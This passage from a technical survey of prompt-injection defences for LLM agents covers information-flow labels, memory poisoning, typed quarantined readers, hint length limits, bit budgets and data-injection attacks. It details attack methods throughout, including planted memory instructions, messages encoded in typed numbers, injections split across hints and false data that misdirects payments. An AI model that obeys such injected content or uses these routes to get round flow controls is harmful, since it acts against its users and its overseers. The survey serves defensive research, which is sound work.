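A more selective system would estimate how much each input mattered and drop the labels of those that mattered little. *GIF* (2026) slightly alters the numerical representation of one stretch of input and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. A small shift means that little information has flowed from that stretch. But *Sightline* (2026) warns that text can decide an output even if the model attends to it only faintly, or if removing it changes nothing. For example, if two of an attacker's emails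 give the same false address, the model will still return that address after either email is removed. Any method that drops labels on this kind of evidence may therefore miss a flow, and *Sightline* argues that such a method must state how often this happens.

### Answering again from trusted sources

Siddiqui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, found a way to use an estimate of influence without relying on it for security. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page giving about 8.4 million and an untrusted page giving around 8 million. The usual rule labels the answer untrusted, even though the trusted page would have been enough to answer the question.

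1. The model answers the prompt *x* using all the retrieved documents *C*, and produces an answer *y*.
2. For a less restrictive label *L*′, the system removes every document whose label doesn't permit a flow to *L*′. It then measures how much less likely the model would be to produce *y* from the remaining documents, *C*′.
3. If the loss is within a chosen tolerance, the model answers again using only *C*′.
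4. The system returns the new answer with the label *L*′ and discards the old one.

The test in the second step is *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*′) ≤ λ, where λ is the tolerance and *U* is negative perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. When there are more than two labels, the system searches down the lattice for the least restrictive labels that pass.

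The estimate in the second step comes from a model, which an attacker can mislead. The label on the final answer is still correct if the documents were labeled correctly, because the model wrote that answer without the excluded documents in its input. At worst, a bad estimate leads to a poorer answer or an unnecessarily restrictive label, which makes the agent less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an attacker could cause such a label by adding distracting material, so that the system never finds a satisfactory answer among the trusted documents.

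In a test on 40 short conversations with a tool-using agent, a less restrictive label was possible in 20. The method found that label in 17 of the 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the models which documents they had relied on worked in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the larger one. The method did less well on a set of questions about news articles, where it improved the label for 57% of the 647 eligible questions with the small model and 39% with the larger one. These models are old, so newer ones may produce better estimates, but the security of the final label doesn't depend on the quality of the estimates.

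With two labels, the method adds one scoring pass and, if the test succeeds, one new answer. With many labels that can't be ranked, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. If a task is known from the start to need a trusted answer, the system can skip the search and retrieve only trusted documents. The method doesn't help with the Project X summary if all four emails are untrusted, because there are no trusted documents left to summarize.

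### Auditing a run afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that reads the log of a completed run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls. Its findings are estimates of influence, and they come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

NeuroTaint first looks for copied content by adding a random marker to each tool result during the run and checking whether the marker appears in a later call. It then looks for shared wording and uses a small language model to find passages with similar meaning, comparing the call first with the whole source and then with smaller pieces. This can catch an instruction that the agent paraphrased.

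If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks whether a source affected the agent's decision without leaving any text behind. Suppose an email announces a new policy of forwarding all mail to a certain address, and the agent later forwards a customer message there that contains nothing from the policy email. NeuroTaint replaces the policy email with a neutral placeholder and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model judges that it would not, this counts as evidence of influence, and the model rates its own confidence in the answer. Because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, it could miss the influence of two emails that give the same instruction.

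Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to tool call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or text that had passed through memory. Many of the false alarms came from outputs that merely covered the same topic as an untrusted source.

The paper reports much worse results for FIDES, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms, but the comparison is less informative than it looks. Many of the false alarms are cases where untrusted data could have reached a call but didn't, which FIDES restricts by design. The misses are harder to explain. In one example, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker's website. Cai and colleagues count this as a flow FIDES can't detect, but under the rules Costa and colleagues published, a call from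 a model that has read the search result is untrusted, and the policy on consequential actions blocks it. The version of FIDES in the comparison relied mainly on known paths between tools, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks.

An audit also can't show whether an influence was legitimate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it.

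### How labels disappear in memory

Many agents save notes for later conversations, but a label that exists only during one run isn't saved with them. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to read an invoice and remember the details. An attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the memory holds the account number without its label, the policy check can't detect that the number came from outside.

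The loss is worse when a model rewrites the text before saving it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent saves this as the user's own workflow. In a later task, the instruction appears to come from the user's history, and a filter that looks for suspicious wording may find none. Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memories from cases based on AgentDojo, without asking them to track sources. Between 96% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or something with similar authority. With memories written by one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B, the agent took the unauthorised action in 49% of the AgentDojo cases and 93% of synthetic cases.

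Planted memories can also persist for a long time. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored instructions, such as to always use a particular tool, in the memories of agents running GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave the agents ordinary tasks in fresh conversations. The stored instruction changed which tool the agents chose in more than 90% of trials, and the effect lasted for over 30 rounds. Agents with no stored instruction, or with a harmless one, never deviated. Newer models may resist better, but the experiment shows why clearing the conversation history isn't enough to remove an attacker's influence.

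A digital signature on a memory doesn't show whether untrusted text influenced it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that if an agent summarises hostile text and signs the summary, the signature is genuine. It proves which agent wrote the memory, but not what that agent had read. The paper also notes that FIDES doesn't keep its labels when a model turns its context into a new memory.

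The obvious fix is to store the label with the text, where the model can't edit it. *Flowsh* keeps labels in the file system's metadata, so a later command or conversation can recover them. NeuroTaint saves its records in a similar way and reconnects them to the text when the agent retrieves it. For rewritten memories, Xu, Xiao and colleagues apply the join rule, under which a statement in memory has no more authority than the least trusted source behind it. Writing "the user confirmed this" in the memory doesn't raise its authority, because the check reads only the separate record. Purchases and other high-risk actions need a recorded confirmation from the user. Their system allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions in tests, as expected if the records are accurate.

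Label creep returns over these longer periods. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that a single label for a whole session soon becomes both untrusted and secret, which makes most of the agent's memory unusable. It labels each memory separately instead. Ouyang and Hou estimate how strongly each old memory influenced a new one, and the new memory inherits an untrusted label only if every link back to the untrusted source is strong enough. This keeps more memories usable, but the label again depends on an estimate, and a memory at the end of a long chain can lose its label. In one of their examples, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove the untrusted label.

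Girrens and Wang's SPA keeps exact labels instead of estimating influence. It stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. When a plan runs, SPA restores the stored value with its original label. When a stored result was available, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks on and 95.4% with them off. The checks reduced task completion more, from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of AgentDojo with several requests per conversation, mainly because they rejected plans that passed outside data to more sensitive actions.

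Paying an invoice is one of those plans. The account number comes from outside whether the invoice is genuine or forged, so a strict check refuses both payments. To pay the genuine one, someone has to endorse the number, which means deciding to trust it for this purpose. *PerMIT* (2026) allows this only after the system has displayed the stored text and received confirmation. The system then saves a trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. The protection depends on that confirmation, and a user who recognises the supplier's name may well approve the payment without checking the account number.

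## What may the quarantined reader tell the planner?

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three newest emails and, if one contains a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. As in the to-do app example, the next action depends on untrusted text that an opaque variable would hide from the planner. CaMeL could handle this because its planner can write the condition into the program in advance and let the interpreter test the hidden value. A planner that works one step at a time needs some information about the emails to choose its next action.

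Costa and colleagues call a task *data dependent* if no fixed sequence of tool calls would solve it for every possible tool output. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data dependent, most of them in the banking and Slack environments.

### Asking a yes-or-no question

FIDES handles the meeting request as follows.

1. The planner calls the mailbox tool, and FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
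2. The planner asks the quarantined reader whether the emails contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be a boolean, meaning true or false.
3. FIDES stores the answer in a second variable. The planner asks to see it, which adds one word to its history.
4. If the answer is true, the planner has the reader extract the date, time and participants into a third variable, which stays hidden.
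5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that third variable as its argument.

Constrained decoding enforces the format in step 2. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the software running the model rules out any token that would break the format before picking one. A hijacked reader can therefore give the wrong answer, but it can't add a sentence to it.

The answer is still untrusted, since an attacker may have chosen it. Under the usual rule, it would make the planner's history untrusted and block the calendar call. FIDES avoids this by adding the answer's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry, bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string, where an enum is a choice from a fixed list and a string is free text. A developer can then write a policy that allows a consequential action based on an untrusted boolean but not one based on an untrusted string.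 Costa and colleagues justify this by arguing that a boolean alone is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. They left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. Their utility figures therefore don't show how useful typed answers are.

Garby and colleagues treat the same step as an explicit endorsement. In their example, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories, as Willison's design also allowed, and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The program maps the reader's answer to an item on a fixed list, then relabels the result as trusted. The developer has to fix the list before the agent reads the email, because if the options came from the email, an attacker could supply an instruction as one of them.

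### Three agents built on typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built a general design on this, called type-directed privilege separation. The reader may give the planner integers, decimal numbers, booleans and choices from a list the developer has written and checked. It can combine these into lists and records, but free text has to stay in opaque variables. For each application, the developer decides in advance which fields the reader fills in. Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way, choosing jobs in which the planner needs the untrusted text.

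The first is a shopping agent that looks for a product matching the user's description in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The untrusted text is the customer reviews, and the reader turns each one into two integers from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review of the right product claims that the product is a banned substance and tells the agent to leave the page. With GPT-4o, the undefended agent fully satisfied 21.8% of 500 requests, and the attack turned it away from 31.7% of the target products it had found without the attack. The defended agent fully satisfied 22.4% of requests, and the attack never worked.

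The calendar agent negotiates a meeting time by email. Its reader converts the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed timetable, and puts the description of the meeting into an opaque variable. The planner compares the slots with the user's calendar, then either proposes other times or books the meeting. In 100 simulated negotiations, the attacker asked for the user's whole week of appointments. The undefended agent leaked private details in 63% of them, and the defended agent in none. Without an attack, the undefended agent scheduled 90% of meetings correctly and the defended agent 91%. However, the agent copies the hidden description into the calendar, which the planner reads. Unless the entry keeps its untrusted label, the attacker's text will reach the planner the next time the user schedules something, a weakness that a test of single negotiations wouldn't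 reveal.

Bug fixing is much harder to fit into typed fields. The reader studies the bug report and the code, then returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three estimates of repair size, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line number, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". The system looks up the file number in its own index, so the reader never supplies a file name. A model that hasn't seen the bug report writes three repair plans from this information. A judge that has seen the report picks one and returns only its number, and the privileged agent carries out that plan.

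With GPT-5.2, this agent fixed 45.0% of 180 real bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, while the undefended agent fixed 68.3%. An injected request to create an extra file succeeded in 98.9% of undefended runs and in none of the defended ones. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lost repairs to the missing description, which explains in ordinary language what goes wrong. Designing the fields also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs, and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

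### Can numbers carry an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues argue that these types can't contain an injected command, because a command needs free text. This is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but not for a number that can be any length, because computers store all text as numbers. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tests whether models obey instructions hidden in invisible characters, encodes each letter as eight binary digits, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 symbols. A list of 96 booleans or a single 29-digit integer could hold the same message.

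The planner would have to recognise the code, decode it and then obey the result. That is much less likely than obeying a plain sentence, but it still depends on how the model behaves, which the separation was supposed to make irrelevant. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists so that a reader can't return enough small values to spell out a message. Their description of the permitted types sets no limit on the size of an integer, although the shopping scores have one. A developer who wants to rule out encoded messages has to set a range for every number, a precision for every decimal and a maximum length for every list.

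A planner can also reconstruct hidden text by asking many small questions, such as what the first letter of a name is, then the second. It may do this simply because it needs the name to finish the task. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) has to address this problem because its planner writes its own questions. The system covers the untrusted parts of a web page with numbered placeholders. The planner picks a placeholder, asks a question about it and chooses the answer's type at that moment, so no developer has to design the fields beforehand.

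To keep answers small, the system requires a minimum and maximum for every number, allows at most ten options in a list of choices, and accepts at most five questions about each placeholder. If a task needs free text, such as the name of a project's main contributor, the user has to approve the text before the planner sees it. The question limit applies to each placeholder separately, so the planner can still receive a lot of information from a page with many placeholders.

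### False answers of the right type

An answer, like a value of CaMeL's `EmailAddress` type, can have the right form and still be false. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and treat misinformation as a separate problem from prompt injection. The two are hard to separate in their shopping test, however, because the attacker wanted the agent to skip a product, and a false score of 0 could achieve that as effectively as an order to leave the page.

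The median gives some protection here. If a product has 20 reviews, one false score can move the median only slightly, and an attacker would need to control about half of the reviews to set it at will. This protection requires a separate reader for each review, as in the map-reduce pattern. Nikolić and colleagues go further and start a fresh reader for every question.

An attacker may not need to hijack the reader. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term *judgment manipulation* for text that contains no instructions but skews a score, a ranking or a decision to accept or reject something. For example, a persuasive fake review can get a high score even when the reader follows the planner's instructions exactly.

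When the planner relies on a single answer, it can't use a median to limit the effect of a manipulated one. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to invite Marko to their "dotfiles" project on the software-hosting site GitLab. The project names are hidden from the planner, so it asks the reader whether each project in turn is called "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. If an attacker's project comes first and its name tricks the reader into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. This attack isn't easy, because the attacker has to anticipate the task and fit the trick into a project name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the planner ask about all the candidates before it acts, and treat more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

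### Twin Agent: free text with a length limit

In *Twin Agent* (July 2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues tried to avoid designing fields for every application. They let the reader send ordinary text to the planner but limited its length. Their system has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent sees everything, including the untrusted text, but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take them but doesn't see the untrusted text.

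1. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and the Safe Agent's history, and works out what it would do next.
2. If the Safe Agent lacks a fact it needs to make the same choice, the Explore Agent writes a short hint. Otherwise it sends nothing.
3. The system cuts or blocks any hint over the length limit. A detector, which is another model, blocks hints that look like injections.
4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, along with a reminder not to treat it as an instruction, and chooses an action.

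Hints can be short because the Explore Agent has access to what the Safe Agent has already seen and only has to supply what is missing for the next step. The bug-fixing agent in the previous design had to pass on everything useful about a report at once.

Hu and colleagues limited each hint to 100 characters for SWE-bench Lite and for 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark. They allowed 200 characters for AgentDojo. The table gives their results against fixed attacks.

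| Benchmark and model | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

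Twin Agent needs the hints to fix bugs in SWE-bench Lite, since a version that allowed no communication fixed none of the 232. Twin Agent also did much better there than the typed design, which scored 45.0% with the same model, although the two tests used different selections of bugs. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which completed 30.9%. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save money, and they put its score with all ten at about 35%.

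The AgentDojo average combines some very different results. Utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks but rose from 43.8% to 56.2% on the banking tasks. Running two agents roughly doubled the cost of the software tasks.

### How safe is a short hint?

Twin Agent depends on the premise that attackers can rarely take over a frontier model with a short injection, and even more rarely with one that also gets past a detector. Hu and colleagues tested this premise with an attack designed for their system. They had a model write and revise malicious hints of up to 100 characters, using the Safe Agent's responses as feedback. None of the 20 resulting hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action in its next step. They then added a note to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, and the agent always did.

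In complete runs, a malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). When Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never succeeded. Success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, and an attacker who can file many bug reports would have many chances to succeed.

These attacks are hard to filter because a false report is close to an instruction for an agent whose job is to fix reported faults. In one of the 11 failures, the hint contained no command, only a false claim that a program wouldn't load because a particular string was missing from the end of a file. The Safe Agent inspected the file, looked for evidence that the string belonged there, and eventually added it.

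The test also left out an obvious attack, which is to split a long injection across several hints. The length limit applies to each hint separately, so thirty steps with 100 characters each would let through 3,000 characters. The premise about short injections doesn't cover this case. Hu and colleagues only asked the Explore Agent to copy a single malicious line as its first hint, and avoided an attack spread over several steps because of its cost.

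Other research only partly supports the premise. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected injections from real web pages and found that closed-source models followed 0.6% of them, while small models followed 4.2%. But most people who plant such text haven't tuned it against a particular model, and the study warns that low success doesn't establish robustness. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested, and newer models weren't consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

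Unlike those two results, *AutoPI* (2026) provides evidence about length. Its successful injections on AgentDojo had a median of only 31 words, or roughly 200 characters, which is the limit Hu and colleagues used for the same benchmark. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, which is well below the frontier, and the attacks didn't have to pass through a second agent and a detector. The result doesn't refute the premise, but it suggests that a limit suited to one model may be too generous for another.

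A typed answer can leave the planner with few enough possible inputs to test them all. If the planner can receive only true or false, its history can take just two forms at that point, however clever the injection, and a developer could test what the planner does in each. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible hints of exactly 100 printable characters, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Hu and colleagues say that their design has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

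### Counting the bits

The capacity of an answer measures how much choice an attacker gets by controlling it. If an answer can take *N* values, its capacity is log₂ *N* bits. The capacities of separate answers add because their numbers of possible values multiply.

| What the planner receives | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
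| Two such scores for each of 20 reviews | 11⁴⁰ | about 138 bits |
| A hint of 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | about 657 bits |
| A hint of 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

Typed answers can together carry more information than they seem to. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on 2,000 files of up to 1,000 lines each, and its reader names five regions of code. Each region then carries about 34 bits and the whole report about 177, roughly a quarter as much as a 100-character hint. Processing the answers before the planner sees them can greatly reduce the total. If ordinary code computes the two medians for 20 reviews, the planner receives under 9 bits from the scores instead of 138.

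The type labels in FIDES don't record how much information the planner has read. Joining two boolean labels gives another boolean label, so ten yes-or-no answers have the same type as one, even though together they carry 10 bits. A policy that accepts untrusted booleans would need a separate limit on how many the planner may read.

*Trident* (2026), a design from November, adds that limit. An administrator gives each task an *influence budget* in bits, and the controller deducts the capacity of every typed answer before the planner receives it. In one example, finding out whether an email contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and finding out which of three known suppliers sent it uses log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The invoice amount stays hidden from the planner and uses none. The deduction depends on the possible answers, so it is the same whichever one comes back.

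A second budget covers feedback. If a tool call might succeed or fail depending on the hidden text, telling the planner the outcome reveals up to 1 bit of information from that text. When a budget runs out, the controller refuses further actions whose outcomes would count against it.

With everything else held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵏ courses of action when the budgets total *k* bits. On the benchmark built for *Trident*, where nearly every task depends on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 5 to 10 bits of feedback.

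### Why one bit can be enough

These figures show how loose such a bound can be. A budget of 26 bits is far too small to hold a written instruction of any length, but it still allows up to 67 million courses of action. Most of them may be harmless, but we can't tell from the number alone whether any are harmful.

A small capacity can also be dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a contractor once the contractor's email confirms that the work is finished. The planner needs only one bit, and the person with the most to gain from a false yes wrote the email. The 138 bits of review scores, by comparison, might at worst make the shopping agent buy the wrong crackers. The harm depends on what the planner may do with an answer, which capacity doesn't measure. (Capacity also limits how much private information can leak through small answers, but there too a single bit may be the one that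 matters.)

Tightening the budget stops some attacks, but it also stops some legitimate tasks. *Trident* replayed its recorded runs to estimate the effect of capping each budget at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. The attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, assuming a user who approves every request. In the original runs, the budgets were too large to stop anything. The protection came from hiding text, from policy checks and from users who refused bad requests.

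The policy in the invoice example limits the damage more directly. The agent may make one payment of at most $5,000, and the account number must come from the company's own supplier records. An attacker who controls every typed answer can make the agent pay the wrong supplier, but can't add a new account. The amount still comes from the email, because no trusted record contains it. A supplier in the records could therefore bill $4,900 for work it never did, and the payment would pass the check.

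## Which attacks does the separation stop?

The false bill gets paid because the policy allows that kind of payment. Most published experiments test a cruder attack, in which the attacker injects text to make the agent take an action the user never requested. Separation stops nearly all of these attacks, but it is much less effective when the attacker only needs to corrupt something the agent was going to do anyway.

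### Injected instructions against FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both planner and quarantined reader. They used one attack throughout, *Tool Knowledge*, in which an attacker who knows the agent's tools writes text telling the agent which calls to make. They chose it because it was the strongest version of the attack that had worked best against GPT-4o on AgentDojo's leaderboard.

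The table compares the number of successful injections, after manual correction, for FIDES and three other agents. The basic agent reads every tool result. In Tool Filter, a defence from AgentDojo, the model starts by discarding any tools the request doesn't seem to need. The variable-passing agent hides untrusted fields as FIDES does, but its planner can't query the reader about them or inspect them.

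| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not tested |
| Variable passing | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding text stopped every attack on the variable-passing agent, even without policy checks. Without checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through because its planner sometimes requested hidden text, and nothing then limited its next actions. With checks on, even the basic agent was secure, but only because the checks blocked most of its actions after it read untrusted text.

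After the manual correction, the zeros mean that no attack broke a policy. AgentDojo's own scoring had counted 160 successes against the basic agent and three against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and discounted three kinds. Some were scoring errors, such as an invitation to a Slack workspace that AgentDojo counted as soon as the agent tried to send it, although the policy blocked the call. Others were actions the policies allow, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. The rest changed only the agent's words, for instance by making it recommend a particular destination. Removing the scoring errors is reasonable, but in the other cases the attacker did get what the injection asked for, so an attacker who only wanted a favourable recommendation could still succeed.

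The labels also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues based them on AgentDojo's own attacks, so no attack in the test could arrive through a field labelled trusted. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of a labelling mistake.

The policies were also looser than the strict rule that every argument must be trusted. For payments and password changes, they required only the call itself to be trusted and ignored the labels on its arguments. A trusted plan could therefore send money to an account number that the reader had copied from an attacker's file. The experiment barely tested this weakness because the injected text was written to trigger extra tool calls.

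### How much a fixed plan stops by itself

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the fixed plan separately from the effect of the labels. They built an agent called Randori in their LLMbda language, which has a machine-checked security theorem for its labelling rules. Randori's planner writes a program from the user's request and tests it on made-up bank data, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. It then writes a final program to run on the real data. The planner can correct its mistakes during testing without seeing anything an attacker wrote.

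Randori was tested on AgentDojo's banking environment, which has 16 user tasks and nine injection attacks that make 144 pairs. Each pair was run three times with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5), for 1,296 runs in total.

In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, the user asks for a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants the agent to send money. A plan for summarising transactions has no payment call, and text in a transaction can't add one. In the other 47 pairs, the plan could contain the call or file read that the attack needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan already includes a payment, and the attacker only has to change where the money goes. The system then has to use the labels to refuse a recipient that came from an untrusted source.

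Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL using two of the models, both with and without its policy checks. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of the runs that finished.

| Agent and model | Plan lacks the needed call (97 pairs) | Plan could serve the attacker (47 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
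| CaMeL without checks, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL without checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL with checks, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL with checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

The two rows for CaMeL without checks show the effect of separation alone. Only five attacks succeeded in 622 runs. Even where the attacker could have made use of the plan, attacks succeeded in just three of 282 runs. This is good evidence for separation, but it left very few attacks for the labels to stop. Adding the checks eliminated the five successes and roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The experiment provides little evidence about how well labels would stop attacks that exploit the plan more skilfully.

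The numbers are also less precise than they look. Only about a third of CaMeL's GPT-5.2 runs finished for the 97 pairs whose plans lack the needed call. Running one pair three times adds less information than testing three different pairs, so Garby and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by pair. Calculated this way, a perfect score in 141 runs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

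Randori's rules are also looser than CaMeL's, a difference Garby and colleagues describe as a deliberate simplification. Among the tools whose rules they list, only the file reader marks its output as untrusted. Transaction descriptions aren't marked, although anyone who sends the user money can write them. An immediate payment needs a trusted recipient, but a scheduled payment only needs a trusted amount. Randori's results therefore don't show that it could stay as secure and useful under CaMeL's full policies.

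Some agents achieve similar scores on AgentDojo without separating the planner from untrusted text. Garby and colleagues compare their results with those of two such agents, TypeGuard and tacit, which use the type systems of Haskell and Scala to restrict what the model's code can do. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and tacit resisted attack in all but one of 1,926 trials across the four environments. Neither agent is protected by a fixed plan, so both rely on the type rules and the model's own resistance. The experiments differ too much to rank the systems.

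### When the user tells the agent to obey a document

Both successful attacks on Randori involved GPT-5.2 and the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner may endorse untrusted values in the programs it writes. Here it endorsed the file's contents before anything had read them, so the policy check accepted the attacker's payment.

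Without that endorsement, the labels would have blocked the payment, but also any genuine one. Garby and colleagues tested Randori without endorsement, but only on the two models that had resisted every attack anyway. They think information-flow rules can't solve this case because the agent would have to judge whether the file's contents were suspicious. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation involved the same kind of task, which CaMeL's designers also exclude from the attacks they aim to stop.

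A similar request defeated the separation itself when CaMeL ran without policy checks. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had to write the plan without seeing the file, so it wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction, with a case for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions. Dongol's result that an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan still holds, but it offers no protection when the plan already contains a call to every tool.

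This happened once with each model and accounts for both of CaMeL's failures among the 97 pairs whose plans should have lacked the needed call. The division into 97 and 47 assumes that the planner writes a program limited to the task. If the request is open-ended, a capable planner may write a much more general program, and the protection then depends on the policy checks.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, handle these requests by asking the user. For example, a user wants the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, but the agent finds a fake project whose guide downloads malicious software. Before the planner can act on the guide, the controller shows the user the text and its source and asks whether to trust it. If the user agrees, the text goes directly into the planner's history. This is a difficult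 decision for a user who may have asked for help because they didn't know how to install the program.

### False data inside a legitimate call

An attacker can also succeed without getting the agent to obey anything. Kim, Choi and Lee use the term *data injection* for an attack that supplies harmful data and relies on the agent's normal efforts to help. For example, a user asks an agent to find recent news and email a summary to Alice. One of the articles contains a phishing link, which ends up in the summary. The agent uses the right tools in the right order and writes to the right person, but the attacker has still used the user's email account to reach Alice. (Their definition also covers the installation guide, where the user's request turns data into instructions.)

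A hijacked reader can damage a legitimate call in other ways. Costa and colleagues point out that an instruction in an email could make the reader produce an empty summary, which FIDES would then send as planned.

The protection depends on which arguments the policy covers. In an example that Garby and colleagues adapt from CaMeL's paper, a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder, but an email contains a hidden instruction to send a cancellation instead. An undefended agent running GPT-4o sent the cancellation. In the separated version, the planner writes the subject and body before anything reads the email, and the policy requires both to be trusted, so the hidden instruction can't change them. But the reader still extracts the recipient's address from the email, and the policy allows an untrusted recipient, so the attacker may be able to redirect the reminder.

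To measure data injection, Kim, Choi and Lee modified ten of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks so that they drew on text an outsider could plausibly write, such as hotel reviews. They then wrote 97 attacks that used phishing links, false information and similar data. Against an undefended agent running GPT-4o, injected instructions worked on 73.2% of user tasks and false data on 45.4%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 12.4% and 38.1%. Claude was much better at ignoring injected instructions but only slightly better at handling false data, perhaps because false data need not look like an instruction. These models date from 2024, so the gap is more informative than the exact rates.

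The system they built, also called Prompt Flow Integrity, reduced both kinds of attack to 0% with all four models they tested. However, they counted an attack as stopped whenever the system warned the user. It warns them whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged tool or the final answer, or when the planner asks to treat that data as instructions. The 0% shows that the system detects these cases, but not how many the user would refuse. On AgentDojo, the system gave about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call. Kim, Choi and Lee also tested a version without these warnings, based on an earlier design called f-secure. This version hid untrusted text from the planner and stopped injected instructions, but not data injection.

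A newer study tested CaMeL against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports these attack success rates on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Data injection |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal checks | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

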